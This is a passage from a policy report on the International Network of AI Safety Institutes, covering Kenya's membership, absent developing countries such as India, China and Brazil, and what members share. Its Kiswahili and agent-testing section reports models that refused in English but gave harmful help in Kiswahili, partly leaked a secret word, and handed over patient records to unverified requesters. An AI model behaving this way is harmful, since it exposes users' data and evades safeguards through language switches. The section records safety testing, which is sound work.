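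This rule is inferred from the list, and none of the founding texts states it. With only eleven signatories, it is easy to find some combination of conditions that fits in hindsight. The evidence for the condition about having no other seat comes almost entirely from Australia, because South Korea had already announced its institute.

The inference also assumes that somebody was choosing the members. Germany and Italy might have been happy to leave the work to the Commission, in which case they stayed out by choice, not because the others refused them.

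Germany should be a fairly good test of the combined rule. According to Pralle and colleagues, Germany's joint statements with Britain and France indicate that its new institute is to join the international network. If the rule is right, Germany should then get a seat alongside the EU's, as France did. If its institute is operating and Germany still can't join, either the rule was wrong about 2024 or the network has since stopped admitting new members.

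## Kenya, the only developing-country member

Kenya fits hardly any of the unwritten rules that might explain the Network's membership. The American government named it as an initial member in September 2024 without giving a reason, and neither the American nor the Kenyan government seems to have published one since. The agreements the two countries made in spring 2024 show fairly well how Kenya became a member, but not why.

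### How Kenya got in

On 24 April 2024, four weeks before the Seoul summit, Raimondo was in Nairobi to announce a partnership on AI and data with Eliud Owalo, Kenya's minister for information and the digital economy. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence, Facilitating Data Flows*, they promised to look for ways to cooperate on AI, "including potential engagement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute". The statement was not binding and did not mention a network of institutes, which Raimondo had yet to announce. The Kenyan newspaper The Star reported in *Kenya, US announce joint digital partnership* (2024) that the pact would establish an AI safety institute. The official text contains no such promise, so the newspaper probably mistook the existing American institute for a new one.

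According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, Raimondo chose Kenya for her first official visit to Africa "because of their leadership in the digital transformation". In the joint statement's section on data flows, the two ministries also recognised a need to bring African countries' perspectives into international mechanisms. These are only hints, but they suggest that her department admired Kenya's technology sector and wanted an African voice in at least one other set of international rules.

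Leaders adopted the Seoul Statement on 21 May without Kenya. Two days later, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that Kenya "intends to join" the new network. *Fact Sheet: Kenya State Visit to the United States* (2024) said Kenya would join through a collaboration between the US institute and "Kenya's equivalent Imagine Tech and Action Lab" on safety research, guidance for evaluations and compatible standards. The fact sheet described the network's institutes in the same words Raimondo had used that week, and it made Kenya fit that description by calling the lab an equivalent of the American institute.

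Kenya was probably not a late substitute for Germany and Italy, because its plan to join was public in May, two days after they had signed in Seoul. CSIS gave the impression that it was a substitute by writing that the September announcement confirmed Kenya "instead" as the final member.

The Network was a small part of the agreements from the visit, which also covered HIV treatment, debt, semiconductors and Kenya's plan to lead a security mission in Haiti. In *Joint Statement by President Biden and President William Ruto of Kenya*, Biden and Ruto (2024) announced that they would set up a Strategic Dialogue on AI. Biden also intended to make Kenya the first major non-NATO ally in sub-Saharan Africa, a status that brings closer military cooperation but no American promise to defend the country. Kenya's seat may have been one more benefit of a relationship that Washington wanted to strengthen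 for reasons mostly unrelated to AI.

Opoku, in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, gives Kenya more of the credit and calls its rise "deliberate, strategic positioning". Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024, and Opoku thinks Kenya was the first African country with such a post. Thigo already sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and Kenya had co-sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI. Opoku runs an index of African AI governance and wants other governments to copy Kenya, so he has some interest in finding a method they can repeat. Some of his other evidence, such as Kenya's national AI strategy of March 2025, dates from after Kenya joined. Still, an envoy who knew the subject would have made Kenya an easier partner for the Americans, and the two explanations are compatible.

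### Who holds the seat

Thigo represented Kenya at the San Francisco meeting in November 2024. *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, from the state broadcaster KBC, quotes him calling Kenya a "founding member" and arguing that the Network would help countries avoid fragmented rules that could hold back innovation. Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* quotes him on making the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations". He did not explain in either account how Kenya was chosen.

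His office is diplomatic. Opoku places it within the Office of the President and Kenya's State Department for Foreign Affairs, and says its job is to connect domestic policy with international negotiations. Another institution therefore had to do the technical work, but it is hard to tell which. The White House had named the Imagine Tech and Action Lab, while the reports on the Network's joint tests credit the Kenyan sections to "Kenya AISI". There is good evidence that Kenya had no such institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office.

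The people are easier to trace than the institution. The reports on the second and third joint tests list the same four apparently Kenyan contributors. One of them, Stephanie Kasaon, also co-wrote the paper by Segun and colleagues, which lists her under "AI Action Lab". She and Michael Michie, another of the four, later worked on *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026), which includes two technology firms, DAIvolve Technologies and Everse Technology, among their affiliations. The Action Lab may be the body the White House meant, but the only evidence is the similar name.

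Most likely, the envoy's office handles the diplomacy and a small group of specialists does the testing under the label "Kenya AISI". Australia has a similar arrangement, but Australia published the names of the organisations that helped it.

### The institute Kenya plans to build

Kenya began drafting a national policy on AI and emerging technologies in November 2025, a year after the San Francisco meeting. The information ministry hoped to finish it by June 2026, and the British High Commission was among its partners, according to Chepkorir's *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026). Britain became the Network's coordinator during the drafting, so Kenya has had close ties with both governments that have led the group.

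On 30 June 2026, the Kenyan cabinet created a standing committee to steer the national AI strategy and coordinate policy across government, as CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes. A plan for an institute became public the following month. According to The Star's *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans data* (2026), the government's policy framework provides for a Kenya AI Safety Institute, which would examine high-risk systems before they come into wide use. It would check whether they are biased, secure and in line with ethical standards. A new national council would oversee the whole framework.

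The Kenyan institute would examine particular systems that people in Kenya were about to use, such as software for deciding who gets a loan, whereas the first institutes set out to test frontier models.

In September 2026, two years after the United States named Kenya as a member, The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* still described the country as moving towards an AI policy. Kenya had a proposed mandate for an institute but no known staff or budget for it.

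### Kiswahili and the joint tests

Kenya's clearest contribution has been to the joint testing exercises. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) names the American, British and Singaporean institutes as the leaders of the first exercise, a pilot in November 2024. Kenya took part in the second and third exercises. The United States, which brought Kenya into the network, is not listed as a participant in the reports on those two.

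The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether two models' safeguards held up in ten languages. The Kenyan team covered Kiswahili (Swahili), an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Singapore ran the tests, and each participant then reviewed the answers in its own languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The reviewers also checked the verdicts of another AI model that acted as an automatic judge.

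The Kenyan reviewers found many answers that mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question or answered a different one. Some refusals were only partial. In one case, a model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed part of it. In others, the model clearly refused in English but gave some of the harmful help in Kiswahili before refusing. The automatic judge was also unreliable. It counted far more refusals than the Kenyans did, yet it missed one that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), a mistake that someone who didn't read Kiswahili would have had trouble noticing.

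In the third exercise, which tested AI agents, Kenya also helped write the test. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted most of its tasks from public benchmarks, but the Kenyan team wrote ten new ones about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools the agents needed. Those ten tasks were only about an eighth of the 79 fraud tasks, but participants used them in every language, so Kenya influenced more than the Kiswahili results.

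In Kiswahili, the larger of the two models behaved safely in about 51% of tasks and the smaller one in about 20%. The smaller model refused none of the 29 openly malicious requests for sensitive information. The larger one sometimes shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking. It did no better in Hindi or Korean, passing 48% and about 40% of tasks, although different people graded each language and may have been more or less strict. The two automatic judges disagreed with the Kenyan graders on about 40% of verdicts, and the Kenyans recommended investing in more graders fluent in Kiswahili.

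The reports credit Kenya with translation, grading, analysis and the new fraud tasks, but not with running models itself. By contrast, Japan and Australia ran some of the second exercise's tests independently, and France and South Korea tried their own variations in the third. It is harder to establish whether Kenya attended meetings after the one in San Francisco, because official accounts list it as a member without recording who attended.

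### An open door or a token seat

Kenya's membership could show that the Network was open to governments without a mature institute. Or the other members may have given Africa one seat to make the group look global, while a few richer countries continued to set its agenda.

The argument for open membership is that Kenya joined with a little-known lab, without having to wait until it had a budget or a building, and then did useful work. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026), who sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, calls the country's participation an encouraging first step but thinks it still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier models and conduct independent tests.

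No other developing country has followed Kenya into the network. Kenya joined through a partnership with the American institute and a state visit to Washington, and most governments cannot arrange a state visit to join a technical group. Membership was clearly open to Kenya in May 2024, but it is much less certain that it was open to other African countries, such as Rwanda or Nigeria.

The first argument that Kenya's seat is token is that it led none of the three exercises. Vij and colleagues say Singapore led the second, while *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as its leaders. Singapore and the United Kingdom each led half of the third. But France and South Korea also led none, and nobody calls their seats token. Kenya may just have had too small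 a team to lead one.

A better argument is that African priorities still seemed marginal after Kenya joined. In an August 2025 paper, Segun and colleagues wrote that African stakeholders had "limited influence" over the emerging agenda for AI safety. Kasaon, one of the paper's 25 authors, had worked on the Network's tests. However, the paper covers AI safety governance in general, not how the Network makes its decisions.

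Orembo's objection would apply even if Kenya had more influence. She argues that the institutes concentrate on what models can do, such as helping with a cyberattack, and neglect the harm that ordinary systems cause where courts and regulators are weak. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance and medical translation that fails in a language nobody tested. She wants African institutions that can produce their own evidence, preferably through a regional institute under the African Union. Kenya's membership cannot replace such institutions, and the Network's founding texts name Kenya as a country, not as a delegate for the continent.

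The Kiswahili work is weaker evidence of African influence than the fraud tasks. The members also tested Farsi and Telugu, and later Hindi, without having Iran or India in the Network, because other members had people who spoke those languages. They could perhaps have found Kiswahili speakers in the same way. The Kenyan team decided what went into the fraud tasks, but Seah and colleagues explain the choice of fraud as a topic by citing the research literature and real-world risks, and do not mention a Kenyan request.

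Three kinds of evidence would help to decide between the two views:

| Evidence | What would favour an open door | What would favour a token seat | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other applications | Another country without an institute gets in | Similar countries apply and the members refuse them | No new members, and no public record of applications |
| Kenya's proposals | The members change their plans because of them | The members regularly ignore them | Ten fraud tasks in the third exercise, but no public record of who proposed the topics |
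| Leadership | Kenya leads a project once it has the capacity | Kenya has the capacity but stays in a supporting role | No Kenyan lead so far, and no sign that its institute has opened |

On this evidence, Kenya has taken a real part in the testing, but there is little evidence that it sets the agenda. One country's admission through a bilateral deal is also very weak evidence of how the members would treat the next applicant. Both views could be partly right, since the Americans may have wanted an African member for appearances and still have been willing to let it do serious work.

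## Which developing countries were absent, and in what sense

Of the eleven developing countries that had signed an international statement on AI safety by the time the Network first met, only Kenya was a member. The other ten include India, China, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, five of the world's seven most populous countries. Their situations were quite different, although all ten are commonly described as "left out". India was still deciding whether it wanted an institute, while China had several laboratories doing similar work and a poor relationship with the Network's main organiser.

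### The countries that signed and stayed outside

Governments had two chances to sign a broad statement on AI safety before November 2024. The first was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to in Britain in November 2023. New Zealand joined almost a year later. The second was the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May 2024. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gives the official list of signatories.

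The table lists every signatory of either text that the World Bank classed as low- or middle-income in 2024. Chile signed both texts, and many writers would count it as part of the Global South, but it is not in the table because it was already a high-income country.

| Country | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Member of the Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | No | No |
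| China | Yes | No, but it attended | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mexico | No | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | No |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | No |
| Türkiye | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes | No |

Seven of the ten absent countries signed both statements, so on paper they were as committed as Kenya. At Bletchley Park, the signatories had also resolved to support something close to the Network's work, "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". They may have meant a loose web of researchers rather than a group of institutes with fixed membership. But Brazil, China and India had all endorsed an inclusive network a year before the smaller Network launched with ten members.

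The ministers in Seoul were more specific. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces their text, in which they planned to share good practice and evaluation datasets "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions" and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. They also recognised that testing methods had to take account of different languages and cultures. India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine agreed to this. The ministers did not mention the network, which the leaders had announced the day before in their own statement. A country could therefore sign the ministers' text and expect to cooperate with the institutes without having a say in the network that was to organise the cooperation.

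The ministers also encouraged developing countries to take part in "joint efforts and discussions", but they did so in a paragraph about the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Their plans for safety testing don't specifically mention developing countries.

Most developing countries are missing from a roster based on signatures. Pakistan, Bangladesh, Vietnam, Egypt, Ethiopia, Argentina and well over a hundred other countries are on neither list. Their absence goes back to the summits' guest lists. Glimpse from the Globe's *Missing SEA(t)*, a commentary on Southeast Asia, describes the Bletchley and Seoul summits as invitation-only and typically limited to countries with advanced AI research. They were invitation-only, but the claim about advanced AI research does not fit very well, since Rwanda and Nigeria signed at both.

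The same commentary claims that Singapore sent the only Southeast Asian delegation to Seoul, but the official list shows that Indonesia and the Philippines signed the ministers' statement. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country to sign the leaders' statement, which may explain the mistake.

### Regions without a member

The members UK AISI listed in July 2026 include no country from Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia, Central Asia, or the Middle East and North Africa. They also include no Pacific island state. Kenya is the only member from Sub-Saharan Africa, and Singapore is the only one from Southeast Asia.

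Three Latin American countries (Brazil, Chile and Mexico) had signed at one or both summits, so the network's members had governments to approach in that region. India was the only signatory in South Asia. No Central Asian or North African country had signed either text, so a network that grew out of the summits was always likely to leave them out.

The gap in the Middle East has less to do with development, since Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which signed both statements, are all high-income countries. No developing country in the Middle East was among the signatories, unless Türkiye is counted as part of the region.

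### Five senses of "left out"

A missing name can mean at least five things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Sense of "left out" | What would establish it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked to sign in Seoul | The hosts' invitations to the leaders' session, or an official's account of them | A missing signature, because the government may have declined |
| No body that could take a seat | No public office doing technical work on AI safety when the members drew up their list | The lack of anything called an AI safety institute |
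| A suitable body, but still not listed | A working body with staff and a mandate, and a later list of members without the country | A government's announcement that it will create one |
| Preferring another forum | A government's decision to turn down the Network or to work elsewhere instead | A speech in praise of the UN, because a country can take part in both |
| Kept out for political reasons | A refused application, or a member's statement that it opposed the country | Bad relations with one of the members |

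A country can be absent in more than one of these senses, and the sense can change over time. A government that had no institute in November 2024 may have opened one since, so "left out" could at first mean a lack of capacity and later something closer to a refusal.

None of the eleven developing countries signed the leaders' statement in Seoul, and Kenya joined the network without having signed it or established an institute. Lacking an institute may still have discouraged others from asking to join, particularly if they believed that members needed one.

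For most of the ten countries, there is decent evidence of what they signed but much less of whether they ever wanted to join the Network. Governments rarely publish failed applications, and the Network has no public procedure for joining that would leave a record. The difference between signing and wanting to join matters most for India, China and Brazil, because they are large and each had, or was planning, some counterpart to an AISI.

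### India before it had an institute

India signed both statements but had no AISI when the Network first met. In October 2024 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology was still consulting on whether and how to set one up, according to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, told a Microsoft event in Bangalore that such institutes seemed to be "the flavour of the day across the world" and that India was trying to establish one to understand the subject better. Security Today's *Indian Govt to launch National AI Safety Institute soon* took this as a sign that the government was finally acting.

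Indian opinion was divided on whether to set up an AI safety institute. Chaudhuri (2024), then director of the New Delhi think tank Carnegie India, described the debate in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, based on conversations with people in industry, government and civil society. Supporters thought that an institute on India's own terms would help international cooperation and encourage other countries in the Global South to follow. It would also give the government technical skills it lacked and make it harder for rich countries to write global norms by themselves.

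The sceptics, in both government and industry, asked whether the institute would become another regulator in a field where many ministries were already involved. Some wondered whether India was only considering it because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri attributed much of this scepticism to a belief that the existing institutes were essentially rule-making bodies. That belief was mostly wrong, since the EU's AI Office was the only member with regulatory powers.

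But differing priorities were also part of the reason, and better information would not have changed them. India had chaired the Global Partnership on AI, and people who helped negotiate its December 2023 declaration told Chaudhuri that access to computing power mattered at least as much as safety and risk. They saw safety as the main focus of countries like Britain and the United States.

Chaudhuri proposed a different kind of institute, one that "does not even need to be called an institute". It would be a physical site linked to existing groups of developers, perhaps at a leading technology university or an incubator for social projects. It would offer laboratories to people working on agriculture, water or health, including technologists from Kenya and Nauru as well as Germany and the United States. It would also provide cheap computing power, and its users could adapt open-source language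 models with data collected in India and similar countries. The ministries would remain responsible for regulation.

This centre would have been useful, but it differs considerably from a body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Chaudhuri wanted it to meet the safety needs set out at Bletchley Park, but he did not explain in much detail how a centre built around innovation would do so. He also did not discuss whether it should join the Network. He reported a growing view among experts that the Network might set global standards for AI safety, which seems a good reason for India to want to join.

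A month later, *India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024) argued for something closer to the existing model. Sahiba, who worked on AI at The Dialogue, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi, wanted a well-funded institute with its own researchers that would test systems, help set standards and advise policymakers. It would concentrate on AI as hospitals, banks and logistics firms use it, and could act as a bridge between rich and poor countries. She expected India to have the first AISI in the Global South, and described it as "part of this global network" just after citing the ministers' statement from Seoul. India had signed that statement, but it was not on the list of members that the United States had published a month before her article.

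Neither Chaudhuri nor Sahiba suggested that India had asked to join and been refused. The best-supported account is that in 2024 India had no body ready to join and had not decided what kind it wanted. It is unclear whether the hosts invited India to sign the leaders' statement.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute and the Network

India announced its institute at the end of January 2025, about ten weeks after the San Francisco meeting. *India Takes the Lead* (IndiaAI, 2025) describes plans to develop the IndiaAI Safety Institute within IndiaAI, the part of the IT ministry that runs the government's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. The institute would use Indian datasets in its research and fit its work to the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity.

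Indian officials call the structure "hub and spoke". A small central office sets the direction, and universities, research institutes and companies carry out the projects. IndiaAI had already chosen eight projects on responsible AI and was inviting bids for more, on subjects such as watermarking, stress-testing tools and deepfake detection. More than four months after the announcement, the institute was still looking for some of its partners. In a later call for partner institutions, IndiaAI (2025) took applications until 9 June, limited each organisation to one proposal and encouraged joint ones.

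A dispersed structure should not have prevented India from taking part. Australia had relied on outside experts for the joint test of AI agents, and an Indian hub could have relied on its partner institutions in much the same way.

The clearest sign that India wanted to take part came in November 2025, with the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). A committee appointed by the IT ministry wrote the guidelines, which set out the government's general approach to AI. The committee wanted the institute to "represent India in international forums such as the Network of AI Safety Institutes" and to make sure that the Network reflected India's perspectives on scale, diversity and inclusion.

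This is good evidence of interest, because the committee named the Network twice and gave a reason for being in it. But the committee was recommending a role for the institute, not applying to join. It did not mention that India was outside the Network or propose steps towards joining. The phrase "India's participation" could even mean just attending meetings as a guest.

There is no public sign that India has applied or that the members have invited it. An obvious opportunity came in February 2026, when India hosted the AI Impact Summit. UK AISI had announced that the members would meet there to compare lessons, try out their approaches on real uses of AI and agree on priorities for the next phase. Five months later, India was still not on the list of members.

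Whether India now counts as a country with a suitable body depends on how far the institute exists in practice. The November 2025 committee called it "recently established" and wanted it to have a dedicated secretariat and adequate resources, which suggests that it had neither. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary published in February 2026 by the government's Press Information Bureau, lists the AI Safety Institute among the new national institutions the guidelines recommended establishing. It also calls for proper resources for the IndiaAI Safety Institute, as if it already existed. On 1 October 2026, twenty months after the announcement, Hindustan Times ran its opinion article urging India to get an institute of its own, warning that otherwise others would define AI safety for the developing world.

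The network admitted Kenya with a little-known lab and no institute, a standard India has easily met since early 2025. India may still fall short of a stricter standard that required staff, a budget and published evaluations. The members have never said which standard they would apply to India, so its absence since 2025 could mean that they are waiting for a more developed institute, that India has not asked to join, or that nobody has decided.

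In July 2026 Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior Indian foreign minister, told the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that the UN was the world's foremost platform for building global consensus. Praise for the UN is to be expected at a UN meeting. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) also reports his view that the Global South must close large gaps in capacity before it can take a meaningful part in AI governance. The 2025 committee wanted India to work with the Network while staying active in the UN, the G20 and the OECD, so India does not seem to have treated the Network as an alternative to those bodies.

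Political exclusion is the least convincing explanation for India's absence. On 15 November 2026 India signed a US-led declaration on protecting the supply chains behind AI, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). Six of the nine other signatories are members of the Network: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. One proposed area of work is AI security and resilience. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) reported that India also stayed out of the organisation that China founded in 2026. The declaration came two years after the Network's members chose each other, and relations can change in two years. Still, it would be strange for Washington to trust India with AI supply chains but object to its joining a group that compares testing methods.

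### China

China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, though it had signed the Bletchley Declaration. According to the UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, China sent officials, academics and people from civil society and leading companies, and joined the AI safety discussions on the second day. The hosts looked forward to "continued engagement" and gave no reason for the missing signature. A Chinese company was among the sixteen that signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit.

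China's relationship with the Network differs from India's mainly because of the United States. Adan and colleagues wrote before the San Francisco meeting that members, especially the United States, had raised concerns about how China might misuse AI. They expected the United States and its allies to be reluctant to include the Chinese government, even though China mattered for frontier AI and had shown some willingness to cooperate on safety. Schumer's warning to the meeting about the Chinese Communist Party and NIST's later talk of countering "authoritarian influence" fit this expectation.

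Raimondo did not want to shut out everyone from China, and Adan and colleagues noted that she had hinted at inviting Chinese scientists to San Francisco. The British government had made a similar compromise at Bletchley Park, where it invited Chinese officials to some meetings and not others. Adan and colleagues thought the Network could make such a compromise more formal. If the members would not accept the Chinese government as an associate member, they could admit particular Chinese institutions as observers, perhaps for a single project with a fixed end date, and end the arrangement if it worked badly.

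They had suitable institutions in mind. China had no official national AISI in 2024, but several organisations did comparable work:

| Institution | What it is | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab | A government-backed research institute | The OpenCompass evaluation platform, and SALAD-Bench, a safety test that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons |
| China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | A think tank inside the industry ministry | Evaluations through its Fangsheng platform, and research on governing large models |
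| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | A university policy centre | An annual international forum, and unofficial talks with foreign experts |

The first two had more experience testing models than Kenya or Australia had at the time, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain China's absence. China lacked a single body that could speak for the government. CAICT came closest because it belongs to a ministry, but that also made it the hardest of the three for the Americans to accept.

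China partly filled this gap in February 2025, when a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris AI summit as their country's counterpart to the AISIs. The association is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, rather than a new government agency with a large staff. Foreign institutes now have somebody to talk to, but they may still wonder how far the association can commit the Chinese government. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Delhi-based Centre for Communication Governance, includes China in a survey of existing and upcoming institutes, so at least some outside researchers now treat China as having an institute.

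The Network did not add China after the association appeared. By then two of the five senses of absence were relevant. China had a body that could arguably join, and the most powerful member government had political reasons to keep China out.

China may also have preferred other forums. It has long argued that AI should be governed mainly through the UN, where every government has a voice and the United States cannot choose the participants. In July 2024, between the Seoul summit and the San Francisco meeting, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. China has since founded an international AI organisation. But its support for the UN has not stopped it from joining smaller meetings when it was welcome, including the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul.

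American reluctance is therefore the best explanation for China's absence, but this is an inference, since neither a Chinese request to join nor a refusal has been made public. If China never wanted to join a group that American officials had organised, their reluctance made no practical difference. Chinese officials may also have wanted to join but not asked because they were sure to be refused, and outsiders could not distinguish that from a lack of interest.

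### Brazil

Brazil's case is the hardest to judge. It signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The British hosts explained that China had attended without signing, but they gave no explanation for Brazil. The list of signatories therefore cannot show whether Brazil stayed away, attended and declined to sign, or was not invited.

Brazil's missing signature also matters in practice, because the ministers' statement is where governments outside the leaders' group agreed to cooperate through their institutes. India and Indonesia can cite the statement if they want to work with the Network, but Brazil can cite only the more general promises it made at Bletchley Park.

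Brazil has had some plans for an institute. The Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University in Delhi includes it in a survey of existing and upcoming institutes, along with India, Kenya and China. This shows that researchers were watching Brazil as a possible addition, but it does not establish that Brazil had a working body with staff and a budget. It would therefore be premature to say that the members ignored a suitable Brazilian institute.

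The centre also warns that the older institutes may be poor models for countries like Brazil, because new institutes in the Global South have less money and fewer technical resources, and face local problems such as bias and low digital literacy. It adds that these countries have little representation in discussions of AI safety, which can affect how their institutes work and which partners they find. If so, lack of capacity and absence from the Network may reinforce each other, because a government without an institute has little to contribute to the Network, and any institute it later creates will start with fewer contacts.

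Brazil has been active in other forums. In July 2025 it hosted a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes China, India and Indonesia, where the leaders called for a global approach to AI with the UN at its centre. Their statement is better evidence of a preference for the UN than one minister's speech, because governments negotiated the text. But India also supported the statement, and four months later an Indian government committee proposed a role for India in the Network. Supporting the UN was clearly compatible with seeking a role in the Network for India, and it may have been for Brazil.

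It is safer to call Brazil "absent" than "excluded", because nothing so far shows that it asked to join, that it declined, or that any member objected to it. Unlike China, Brazil had no obvious dispute with the United States over AI that would explain an objection in 2024.

### Indonesia, Nigeria, Rwanda and Chile

Indonesia signed both statements and is the largest country in Southeast Asia, where only Singapore has a seat. Glimpse from the Globe offers two explanations for the region's absence from AI forums in general. One is non-alignment, as governments avoid meetings that would make them appear to side with the United States or China. The other is limited capacity, as most countries in the region spend less than 1% of GDP on research and development and often lose skilled people to jobs abroad.

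Non-alignment is a poor explanation for Indonesia's absence, because the country was willing to sign two texts that Britain had helped to organise. It is an even poorer one for the Philippines, a treaty ally of the United States. Limited capacity is a more plausible explanation. The commentary describes Indonesia's cybersecurity funding as limited and ranks the country 42nd in an index of government readiness to use AI. But Indonesia also has a national research agency that has worked with startups and international charities on using AI to predict floods and volcanic eruptions. That work is very different from testing language models, but the agency could have given Indonesia a scientific office to start from, much as CSIRO did for Australia.

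Nigeria and Rwanda also signed both statements and had the same formal position in Seoul as Kenya. None of the three had an AI safety institute, so the visible difference is Kenya's bilateral deal with the United States. The signatures do not show whether Nigeria or Rwanda sought a similar deal.

Chile also signed both statements. It is too rich to count as a developing country by the World Bank's measure, but its absence still contributes to the gap in Latin American membership. Chile and Mexico were the only Latin American governments that signed in Seoul, so they would have been the most natural ones to ask if the members had wanted a country from the region in 2024. Chile's signatures show that it supported cooperation on AI safety, but not that it wanted to join the Network.

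## What members get that non-members do not

Members' clearest advantage over India, Brazil and the other absent countries is a say in how governments measure AI. Membership could also bring training and contacts. The Network does not give members access to unreleased models. Outsiders miss only some of the test results and methods, because members publish much of what they learn from testing together.

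### Access to unreleased models

An institute that tests a model before release can warn the developer while there is still time to change the model. Developers decide which governments get early access, and they have mainly chosen the American and British ones, under separate agreements. The two countries' institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under these agreements in 2024. The Network's founding texts do not entitle the other eight members to the same access.

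Adan and colleagues considered whether developers should give the whole Network access to their unreleased models. They thought this could let more institutes run their own tests, let companies deal with many governments at once, and help members agree on common testing protocols and incident reports. They still advised against it, for three reasons.

The first was that developers give the institutes technical details that others could use to copy a model or its dangerous abilities, and some members protect such information less well than Britain and the United States. The second was that the parties probably didn't want a wider arrangement. Companies may prefer to choose who sees their models, particularly because one member, the EU's AI Office, can regulate them, and the American and British institutes may not want to duplicate relationships they already have. The third was that the Network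 has no power over the companies. Adan and colleagues thought that developers cooperated with the American and British governments largely because they were located in those countries and open to pressure from those governments.

These arguments date from 2024, but the later joint tests are consistent with them, because anyone could already download every model that the members have named in those tests.

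### What the British and American institutes should share

The two institutes also have a lot of information that the other members lack. Attendees at the Network's first meeting committed to sharing research findings, results from their own evaluations and technical tools "as appropriate", so whoever has the information decides whether to share it.

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, proposed a way to decide what the two institutes should share with the Network. Thurnherr considers whether the information is proprietary, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If neither is true, the institutes should share it by default. If either is true, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. In unclear cases, the decision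 depends on each country's priorities.

The first two columns below follow Thurnherr. The third compares the proposal with what the members have published.

| Thurnherr's category | Examples | What a non-member can get |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers", to share by default | Lessons on setting up an institute, evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Much of it, including the Network's guidance and Britain's Inspect software |
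| "Gray area", to decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts, test results once a model is out | Reports on the joint tests, with some details withheld |
| "High trust", not to share with the Network | Access to unreleased models, test results before release, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Nothing through the Network, and members have no right to it either |

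A government starting an institute would probably gain most from the first category, which is also the safest to share, so there is little reason to limit it to ten members. Membership could matter more in the middle category, because an institute might show a colleague results that it would not publish. But Thurnherr was describing what the two institutes should do, and there is no public record of how much they share in private.

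### The joint tests

The members have published results from three joint exercises. The Network ran them mainly to compare methods, so the scores are only a rough guide to how safe the models are.

| Exercise | Members taking part | Models tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Led by the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Several |
| Second, February 2025 | All except the United States in the full report, but the US helped to analyse the cybersecurity half | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu |
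| Third, July 2025 | All except the United States | Two unnamed models acting as agents in the fraud and data-leak half | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Telugu |

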